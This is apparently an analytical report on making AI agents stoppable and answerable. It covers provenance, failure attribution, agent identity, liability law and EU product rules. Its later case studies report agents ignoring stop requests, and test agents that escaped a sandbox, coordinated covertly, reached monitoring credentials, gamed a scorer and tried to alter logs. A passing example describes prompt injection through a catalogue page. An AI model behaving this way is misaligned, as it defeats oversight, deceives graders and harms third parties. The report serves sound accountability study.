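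The remaining study examined what an auditor can recover if the logs are missing. Its method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. In tests with four to six agents, an auditor with the keys could assign 82% to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, the method attributed text to the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, though competing methods reached at most 4.2%. The method must be set up beforehand, and it can identify which agent wrote a text but not whether anybody approved an order.

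Nobody has yet combined these parts. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not audited any deployed system on all five dimensions.

### What provenance adds

A log lists events in order, while provenance connects an action to the instructions, data, components and delegations that led to it. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that assigning responsibility also requires knowing which party answers for each component, how much that party contributed to the harm, and what it could reasonably have foreseen.

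One proposal defines a party's contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's relevant decisions were removed or neutralised. Suppose an AI agent overspent, and this was 90% likely as things stood. It would have been 10% likely if the vendor's software had insisted on approvals, and 50% likely if the buyer had set a spending limit. The vendor's contribution is then 0.8 and the buyer's is 0.4. If both could have foreseen the harm, the vendor bears twice as much responsibility as the buyer. A party that could not have foreseen the harm bears none. The test is what a reasonably informed party in its position would have anticipated, so a vendor cannot avoid responsibility by failing to test its software.

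Hu and colleagues assign whatever is left over to institutions, such as certifiers, that could have closed the gap, but their formula does not determine how much that should be. The formula also works poorly when either of two causes would have been enough. If the catalogue page had been misprinted, a careful model would have made the same mistake as a careless one. Removing either cause alone would not have prevented the mistake, so the supplier and the laboratory would both score zero.

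No log contains these probabilities. Hu and colleagues describe the measure as a theoretical anchor that investigators might approximate by replaying a run with one element changed. In preliminary experiments on four benchmarks, they trained monitors to predict from the early part of a run whether it would fail, and the predictions were much better than chance. In one web-navigation example, a badly chosen search query carried a failure risk of 0.51. They trace this to a developer who had not specified limits for searches, but the monitor's output shows only that runs with such queries often fail. That is useful for deciding when to intervene, but it does not establish that the developer caused the failure.

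Provenance can also be wrong when the action is right. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) gave a small language model five workplace decisions, three times each, along with a search tool for company documents. The model chose the expected action all 15 times, but in six runs it cited documents that had no authority over the decision, such as a research note on a biometric proposal. The purchasing agent could likewise order the right number of screws under an expired spending policy, and nobody would notice until an order went wrong.

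Salas distinguishes this decision provenance from execution provenance, which is evidence that a task was completed, and change provenance, which shows what work depends on a rule that has since changed. In all three runs of a test on approving a new vendor, an agent declared the job finished although evidence for one agreement was missing. Software that checked the evidence kept the task open. In another test, a privacy rule changed partway through. Using records of which tasks depended on that rule, the software redid three tasks across three runs, compared with 18 for a cautious rerun of everything.

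Salas had written these small cases himself, and a broader test went badly. He applied a fixed rule for whether a file was complete to 30 files prepared separately from the rule. It caught all 23 incomplete files but also rejected all seven complete ones, so even software that enforces a record-keeping rule perfectly can reject good records if the rule is bad.

### How well anyone can find the mistake in a complete log

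Even with a full log, the finance director still has to find the entry where things went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find it. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset, Who&When. Three experts marked the decisive step in each failure, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The work took them 84 hours, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the answers. The best automated accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

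Newer models do better on the same dataset. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of five recent commercial models picked the right step in 52% of short logs and 39% of long ones. The best score for naming the agent in long logs was 82%.

Tests with planted errors can make attribution methods look much better than tests with natural failures do. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier that found 91% of errors researchers had inserted into mostly short runs. The same method, retrained on natural failures, found 27%. Attribution in single-agent runs with planted errors is now so easy that *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), a paper on improving harnesses, excludes these runs from its tests as "nearly saturated".

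Three other papers have tested attribution on natural failures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used complete records of 220 failures. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 much longer records. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on finding the first mistake in software and computer-use runs.

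| Failed runs | Average steps | Tested by | Best score for the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 6 | Duan and colleagues | 91% |
| Who&When, short logs | 9 | Zheng and colleagues | 52% |
| Who&When, long logs | 29 | Zheng and colleagues | 39% |
| Complete records | 27 | Chen and colleagues | 33% |
| Software and computer use | About 30 | Rahman and colleagues | 27% and 32% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | Zhang and colleagues | 24% |

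The tests used different models and methods, so the table does not show how much length alone matters. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model for the task, and it beat all six leading models, so the scores may well improve.

Missing information makes it harder to tell which agent went wrong and at which step. Chen and colleagues tested the same method on complete records and on records of only what each agent had written. Without the agents' inputs and the details of how the system was set up, the method's accuracy in naming the exact step fell from 30% to 17%. Its accuracy in naming the agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. A vendor that stores only its agent's replies may therefore be able to say which sub-agent went wrong but not when or why.

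One case in LongRCA Bench closely resembles the screws example. A travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food budget but not the hotel price, so a reader could easily have concluded that somebody had verified the figures.

People also find this hard. When two LongRCA annotators independently studied the same failure, they chose the same step only 40% of the time and the same role 66% of the time. Experts then settled the disagreements.

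Identifying the decisive step is difficult partly because the answer depends on how "decisive" is defined. Suppose the furniture company had a second agent to check quantities, and it let the order through. Chen and colleagues would select the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under the LongRCA rules, the decisive step would be the purchasing agent's original misreading. A complete log supports both answers, and the finance director might use the first to improve the checks and the second to complain to the laboratory.

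She also can't assume that failures will be obvious. Rahman and colleagues found agents that had done serious damage in runs scored as successes. One agent had run out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room. In 38.5% of the runs where an agent made a mistake, the agent never detected it. A company that opens its logs only after a reported failure would miss such cases.

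At these levels of accuracy, automated attribution is good enough to decide which entries to read first, but not to decide who is liable.

### Who stands behind an agent

The screw supplier's records show that an order came from the company's account, but not that software placed it. For such cases, Shavit and colleagues suggested giving each agent an identifier. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes similar proposals to link each running AI system to an accountable party. Alan Chan and colleagues surveyed such measures in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), but Nian and colleagues note that Chan's team did not build a complete audit system.

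An identifier names an agent but does not show that anybody authorised it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed delegation credentials to fill this gap. These could build on the services that people already use to log in to websites. The login service would issue a token recording that a particular user has authorised a particular agent to carry out certain tasks. The paper also distinguishes local identifiers, which mean something only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that anybody on the internet can look up. The supplier would need a global identifier, or some way of asking the furniture company what its local one meant.

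With such a token, the supplier could see that the purchasing agent was acting for the buyer and was allowed to spend up to $1,000 per order. It could then refuse the $3,000 order. If it accepted an order within the limit, it would have evidence of who had granted the authority.

A token still does not show that the buyer wanted 300 boxes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol comes closer because it ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction. If the buyer had signed for three boxes, an order for 300 would not have matched the authorisation. *Provable Authority* proposes checking limits on total spending as well. A nightly limit of $10,000 would have stopped the agent after three orders, even if three sub-agents had been ordering separately.

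A valid token doesn't show whether someone tricked the agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes agents that hold proper credentials but follow an attacker's text. For example, a catalogue page might contain hidden instructions to order from a different supplier. The credential would correctly lead back to the buyer, who had nothing to do with the attack. Delegation between agents is harder still, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists it among the problems for the future.

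Few deployed agents carried even basic identification at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used products. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Practice may have improved since, and some companies may do more than they publish.

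Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, and its signature identifies the product, not the customer. To identify the customer, the supplier would have to ask OpenAI, which could help only if it had kept the records and was willing or obliged to share them.

### Whether written reasoning explains the action

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 products showed it alongside a detailed list of actions. Suppose the purchasing agent wrote at 11.05 p.m., "The catalogue lists screws singly, so I need 300." This is better evidence than an explanation requested a week later, because it was written before the order and was part of the model's input when it placed the order.

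A log of a model's written reasoning proves only that the model wrote it. Calculations inside the model produced the action, and the written reasoning may leave out whatever determined it. Developers who penalise a model for what its reasoning reveals may also train it to reveal less.

Zheng and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a model's answers can fail to reflect information it holds internally. They asked small open-weight models to find the mistaken step in a log, and also trained a simple classifier to find it from the models' internal activity. For Qwen 7B, the classifier picked the right step in 48% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. The experiment does not measure how often an agent's stated reasons are the real ones, because the models were diagnosing other agents' failures, not explaining their own actions.

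An investigator can test an explanation by replaying the run with the same inputs but changing the sentence in the model's written reasoning to "The catalogue lists screws by the box of 100, so I need three." If the model now orders three boxes, the written reasoning probably influenced the order. If it still orders 300, something else led to that number. Models vary from one run to the next, so she would have to repeat both the original and the edited run many times. She would also need the exact inputs, the settings and the same version of the model, which the vendor and the laboratory may not have kept.

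## When the prospect of paying makes someone stop an agent in time

If the finance director obtains the whole record, from the buyer's list to the supplier's ordering tool, she can argue about liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Liability applies after the event, but it may also change what people do beforehand. A vendor that expects to pay for a night of bad orders has a reason to keep an engineer on duty who can halt the agent. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable is the best way to guarantee safety. If he is right, governments could let companies decide how to stop their agents.

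### Four routes to a claim

Tort law, which deals with wrongs outside contract, treats AI systems as objects that cannot bear legal responsibility (*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, 2025). Someone who is harmed therefore has to sue a person or a company instead of the agent, and can do so in four main ways.

The first is negligence. In the UK, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm and loss. The duty covers only injuries that a reasonable person could foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that foreseeability is hard to show against an agent's user, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. This should get easier as the dangers become better known. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework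 if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. A company that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, and the victim would bear the loss.

Product liability avoids this problem because the claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. However, US courts often refuse to treat software as a product. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that they regard software as supplying information and ideas, so claimants have to prove negligence instead.

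An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and a principal is bound by what an agent in the legal sense does within its authority. *Operational Agency* argues that an AI agent fits neither rule well, because it cannot consent to a legal relationship and its autonomy weakens the control that an employer's liability depends on. A court could instead treat the AI agent as a tool, so that whatever it does counts as its operator's own act.

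The last route is contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites US and Indian legislation that recognises contracts formed by electronic agents, so the furniture company is probably bound by its screw orders. Whether it can recover the money from the vendor depends on their contract, and a vendor's standard terms may limit or exclude its liability. Contracts can also move losses onto customers. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade report.

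*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that these rules already supply the basic tools. Manufacturers answer for defects, users answer for careless use, and courts decide what was reasonable. But much still depends on evidence. In one of the paper's own examples, a motorcyclist sued General Motors after a self-driving test vehicle hit him, and the parties disputed what the safety driver and the system had each done.

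### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling involves the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The adjudicator read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care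 to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another.

Air Canada also lost because it did not produce evidence. It relied on the terms of its contract but did not provide them. It disputed the reduced fare but offered no figure of its own, so the adjudicator inferred that any evidence it had would not have helped its case. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

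The decision is a weak precedent. The legal scholar Steve Hedley, in an email to other academics, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). A German court has since reached a similar result in a larger dispute. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that in June 2026 it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Both cases concern what an AI system told people, and neither system was carrying out a multi-step task.

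Lawyers still have to argue largely by analogy about AI agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents on who pays for the damage agents do or how careful developers have to be. According to Stanciuc, a case under the main US law against hacking depends on showing intent, which is difficult when an agent acted alone. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could therefore do something that would be a crime for a human and leave nobody liable.

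### Shavell's comparison

Even if courts settled all these questions, companies might still take too little care. The economist Steven Shavell explained why long before anyone built an AI agent. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

1. whether private parties or a public authority know more about the risky activity
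2. whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it
3. whether they would face a lawsuit at all
4. what each system costs to run

In the furniture case, the first factor favours liability because the company knows its own purchasing far better than any inspector could. The fourth often does too, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors must also visit companies whose agents never cause trouble. The second and third can defeat liability altogether.

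Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $500m of harm, and its deployer can be certain of preventing that harm by spending $1m on people to watch the agent and halt it if necessary. Without watching, the expected harm is $5m, so watching is worth it for society.

The deployer has only $10m in assets. If the worst happens, it goes bankrupt and loses $10m, however much harm it has caused. Its expected loss is 1% of $10m, or $0.1m. Watching the agent to avoid this loss would cost $1m, so the deployer does not watch. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will identify it, its expected loss falls to $0.05m.

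| Deployer's assets | Chance that victims identify it | Expected loss if it does not watch | Does it pay $1m to watch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 100% | $0.1m | No |
| $10m | 50% | $0.05m | No |
| $200m | 100% | $2m | Yes |
| $200m | 25% | $0.5m | No |
| $1bn | 100% | $5m | Yes |
| $1bn | 10% | $0.5m | No |

A deployer that is certain to be found has a financial reason to watch its agent only if it has at least $100m in assets. Even a company that could cover all the harm will not watch if its chance of being found is below 20%. Better records and agent identifiers would raise that chance, but they would not increase the small deployer's $10m in assets.

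The problem continues during an accident. Once the agent has done $10m of harm, the deployer already owes everything it has. The victims would bear the remaining $490m, so liability gives the deployer no further reason to halt the agent.

### What this means for a stop requirement

Liability is therefore a poor substitute for a stop requirement where an agent could do far more harm than its deployer could pay for, or where victims might never trace the harm to the deployer. A requirement can work there because it applies before any harm occurs. Suppose an inspector has a 60% chance of catching a deployer that does not watch its agent, and can fine it $2m. Not watching would then cost the deployer an average of $1.2m in fines, so it spends the $1m on watching. The fine works because a company with $10m can pay it, whereas a $500m fine after the catastrophe would have no more effect than a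 lawsuit.

Requirements can also be wasteful. Suppose a night watch would cost the furniture company $50,000 a year, and there is a 2% chance each year of a runaway night that costs it $240,000. The expected loss is $4,800 a year, so a rule that made the company employ a watcher would waste more than $45,000 a year. The company can work this out itself, since it would bear the loss and could afford it. It might choose a nightly spending limit instead, which costs almost nothing.

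A regulator also has to know the risk. If the chance of the $500m accident were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected harm would be $0.5m and watching would not be worthwhile. Nobody has reliable figures like these for agents. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds neither liability nor regulation better in general, because regulators lack perfect information and deployers may avoid being sued or be unable to pay. Using both is usually best.

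The example assumes that deployers care only about money. Many would also want to avoid hurting people, losing customers or going to prison, and some would watch their agents for those reasons. Others might treat a 1% chance as zero.

### Making somebody able to pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what it owes. Three remedies are meant either to restore its reason to take care or to find a defendant with more money.

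Compulsory insurance makes the deployer pay for the risk in advance. With $500m of cover, a fair premium would be $5m for an unwatched agent and close to nothing for a watched one, so the deployer would spend $1m on watching to save $5m. With only $50m of cover, the premium for an unwatched agent would be $0.5m. The deployer would also expect to lose $0.1m from its own assets, for a total of $0.6m. That is less than the $1m cost of watching, so it would again choose not to watch. The cover has to be at least $90m for the deployer to choose watching.

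The insurer also has to check that somebody is watching. If it cannot, it will charge the same premium either way, and the deployer will save the $1m by having nobody watch. Premiums are also hard to set for accidents that have hardly ever happened.

*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade on their own, compares insurance with two alternatives. The first is for the agent to post collateral in cryptocurrency, but in the paper's example a company with $10m could not put up the $100m needed. The second is for the agent's human sponsor to bear full liability, but the paper objects that sponsors would then keep tight control of their agents and limit what they can do. For anyone worried about runaway agents, tight control is the purpose of the rule, but it can go too far and prevent useful tasks such as paying a gas bill. Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, reports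 that JPMorgan has blocked outside agents from customers' accounts altogether because of security risks, and Sunil (2026), in *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*, describes similar restrictions at other large US banks that fear unauthorised transactions and losses.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages for near misses. A court cannot collect $500m from a small company after a catastrophe, but it can collect some damages after a minor accident that shows the company was running the same risk. It could set those damages high enough to cover the catastrophic harm that nobody would be able to pay for.

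In the example, that uncollectable harm is $490m. If near misses are 70 times as likely as the catastrophe, an unwatched agent has a 70% chance of a near miss. An award of $7m for each would make the deployer expect to lose $4.9m, so it would pay for watching. But if near misses are only five times as likely, each award would have to be $98m, which the deployer could not pay. It would expect to lose about $0.5m from near misses and $0.1m from the catastrophe, so it would again leave the agent unwatched.

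A near miss that did $100,000 of damage would lead to punitive damages 70 times as high, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the harm would be constitutional. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the likelihood of a disaster that did not happen, and a high estimate could ruin a company for a small mistake.

The third remedy is to make developers pay as well as deployers. A large AI laboratory could afford far more than $10m, so it would have reason to insist that its customers watch their agents. US politicians have proposed several versions of this. Stanciuc describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they had not reasonably restricted their models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken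 reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Other senators want both civil and criminal liability for makers and users, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The main objection is that the developer may be in a poor position to prevent the harm. As Eastland notes, a model's behaviour depends on both the developer and whoever deploys it. The laboratory in the furniture case did not know the company's spending limits, and it could have stopped the agent only by stopping every other customer's agent too. If the laboratory paid for everything, the vendor and the buyer would also have less reason to be careful. Making all three liable avoids that problem, if courts can work out their shares.

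### The EU's new product rules

The European Union has adopted part of the third remedy in its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853). The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

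Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's system under its own name. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable too, which could include the laboratory whose model a vendor used. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a vendor that builds it into a commercial agent is liable for its defects.

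Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so it cannot use the excuse central to the responsibility gap argument, that it could not have predicted the behaviour.

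The furniture company would nevertheless recover nothing for its screws. Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Financial loss alone does not count. If a household agent turned off the heating in January and the pipes burst, the owner could claim for the ruined floor. She could also claim if the agent deleted her family photographs. If it sent her savings to the wrong account, she would have to rely on contract or another part of national law.

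If a claim does qualify, the directive lets a claimant who presents a plausible case ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for instance because she would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

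A defendant only has to disclose what it has, which might tempt a vendor to keep no logs. The directive partly counters this by having the court presume a defect if a product cannot log its operation as EU or national law requires. A missing stop control leads to the same presumption only if a mandatory safety rule requires one and is meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Without such a rule, the claimant has to persuade the court that people were entitled to expect a working control. A legal requirement to make agents stoppable would therefore also make it easier to sue over agents that can't be stopped.

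Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from something within their control, whether software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates. Suppose a vendor sells a household agent in January and an update in June makes it misread medicine doses. The vendor is liable for the resulting injuries, so it has a continuing reason to monitor and correct the agent. A manufacturer could shorten the period of liability by giving up the ability to update its product, but it would then be less able to fix defects.

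The directive gives less protection to victims of a company that cannot pay. When several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and none can exclude her claim by contract. So a laboratory could have to pay for injuries that bankrupted its customer, unless it proved that the defect came from the customer's own design or instructions. If every liable company is insolvent, member states may set up a compensation scheme, but the directive requires neither a scheme nor insurance.

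### What the withdrawn directive leaves open

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI. That answer is not enough by itself, because rules aimed at preventing harm do not establish who will compensate a victim.

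*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) identifies harm during testing as one of the gaps in the debate. The product directive exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September was still in training. If it had injured somebody in Europe, OpenAI could have argued that there was no product to sue over, and the victim would have had to sue under national law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development.

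## Whether either goal can be met without the other

A company that expects to pay for its AI agents' mistakes has a reason to make the agents easier to stop, so progress on one goal can bring progress on the other. Whether a company could fully achieve one goal and fail at the other is a separate question. If it could, someone would have to test the off switch and check the records separately, because a good result on one would not show whether the other was adequate.

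The argument that the two properties are independent runs as follows:

1. Whether an agent is stoppable depends on what would happen if an authorised person tried to halt it. That in turn depends on the controls, the time available and the agent's own behaviour.
2. Whether an agent is answerable depends on what evidence exists of its past actions and on who has a duty to account for them.
3. People can change the controls and leave the evidence and duties as they are, and they can change the evidence or duties and leave the controls as they are.
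4. An agent can therefore be stoppable without being answerable, and answerable without being stoppable.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In the furniture case, the vendor could remove the stop button from its software but leave the log and the contracts unchanged, and the finance director's inquiry would be no harder. The vendor could also wipe the log every midnight without affecting the button. Similarly, a car can have good brakes without a number plate, or the reverse.

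This shows only that either goal can be met without the other. The two may still usually be met together, just as taller people are usually heavier even though height and weight can vary separately. Real cases can show whether one goal is met without the other outside invented examples, and what tends to connect them.

### Known owners and no working stop

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US brokerage, placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), or over $10 million a minute on average. Knight's software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but it acted on outside systems at high speed with nobody approving each order.

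Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* summarises the regulator's case. Knight had updated the software that sent its orders to market, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code had a feature that told the server to stop sending orders once it had filled the original order, but Knight had moved that feature and never retested the code.

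Knight was clearly the party that had to answer. It bore the losses, and in October 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The SEC (2013) found that the firm had lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. According to the law firm WilmerHale's note on the settlement, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the controls trading firms need include some that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

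In a smaller case from February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, had connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and a screenshot in which she repeatedly tries to stop the agent while it keeps running commands. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, so she ran to the computer it was on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes there.

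Yue's messages were stop requests, which the agent ignored. Killing the processes was an external stop, and it worked. Whether she could stop the agent therefore depended on where she was. She could find out what it had done from anywhere, because it listed its commands in the chat and she knew whose agent it was. The evidence is Yue's own account and screenshots, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails. The case is also an easy one for answerability, because Yue was both the agent's owner and its victim.

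### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used online library of AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Agents running on those models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table draws mainly on the technical report OpenAI published in August and gives times in UTC.

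| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Traces an alert to the ExploitGym tests; on-call staff advise that the tests need not stop | |
| 5 to 7 July | Takes a compromised internal service offline, then resumes the tests | |
| 11 to 13 July | Does not notice the break-in | Detects the intruders and cuts them off |
| 16 July | | Discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were |
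| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | Receives an alert at 12.03 and begins stopping the tests at 17.37 | |
| 20 July | Learns that its own agents were probably the intruders | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced stolen credentials |
| 21 July | Names its models in public | |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything using the main model's family is shut down | |
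| 29 July | Finds and stops one more version of the model | |

OpenAI had its best early chance to stop the tests on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A security tool had flagged suspicious activity, and staff correctly traced it to agents that were using one service both to leave one another messages and to move through the internal network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen the messages, and some forbidden internet access, a month earlier. Staff judged that they did not need to stop the tests in June, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they tried and failed.

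OpenAI acted on 5 July, after the agents had used an internal service so heavily that it went down. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the public internet again the next day.

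Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own side. The agents' last recorded action there came at 14.14 on 13 July, after its security team had cut network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the official timeline by the Italian company noze. Accounts differ on how quickly Hugging Face reacted. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that two days passed between detection and the end of the attack. Hugging Face's own statement, published on a Thursday, puts the detection "earlier this week", which suggests a shorter gap because the attack ended that Monday.

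That statement, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), shows how much a victim can find out without learning who is responsible. The company used its own AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, separated real damage from decoys, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. But it did not know which model had powered the intruders, or whether it was an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards defeated.

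OpenAI's staff read about the intrusion and wrote to Hugging Face the next day to ask whether it had exposed any OpenAI data. (Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* repeats a Reuters report that the companies did not communicate until 20 July. Reuters' sources may not have known of, or counted, a routine customer enquiry.)

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about its own systems that finally led it to halt the tests. Responders took just over five and a half hours to begin stopping the active runs, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI did not yet have any indication that this activity was connected to Hugging Face.

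On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two because an intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible by reporting the theft to the victim. Security Affairs' *Reuters*, which summarises the news agency's reporting, dates the discovery to the weekend of 18 and 19 July and places it in OpenAI's logs. In both accounts, OpenAI made the discovery after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

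Hugging Face therefore stopped the intrusion a week before anybody established whose agents were behind it. According to OpenAI's timeline, it too began stopping the tests before it knew that they had harmed another company. The delays came from noticing too late and misjudging the early signs. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had received one in June.

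### From a name to an account

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the source of the attack. This settled whom Hugging Face could ask for an explanation. The explanation took longer, and part of it is still in dispute.

OpenAI stated in July that the agents had gone to extreme lengths to find solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, disagreed after studying about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their written reasoning. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their finding that the agents could already produce the answers before they attacked, and that they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could pass the answers off as legitimately found. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still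 describes the agents as looking for solutions.

The reviewers could also identify individual agents, not just a company. They found that 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and that 700 of those went on to take part in the attack. They could do this only because the records had survived. According to the reviewers, the agents had put a good deal of effort into altering the logs of their own actions to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

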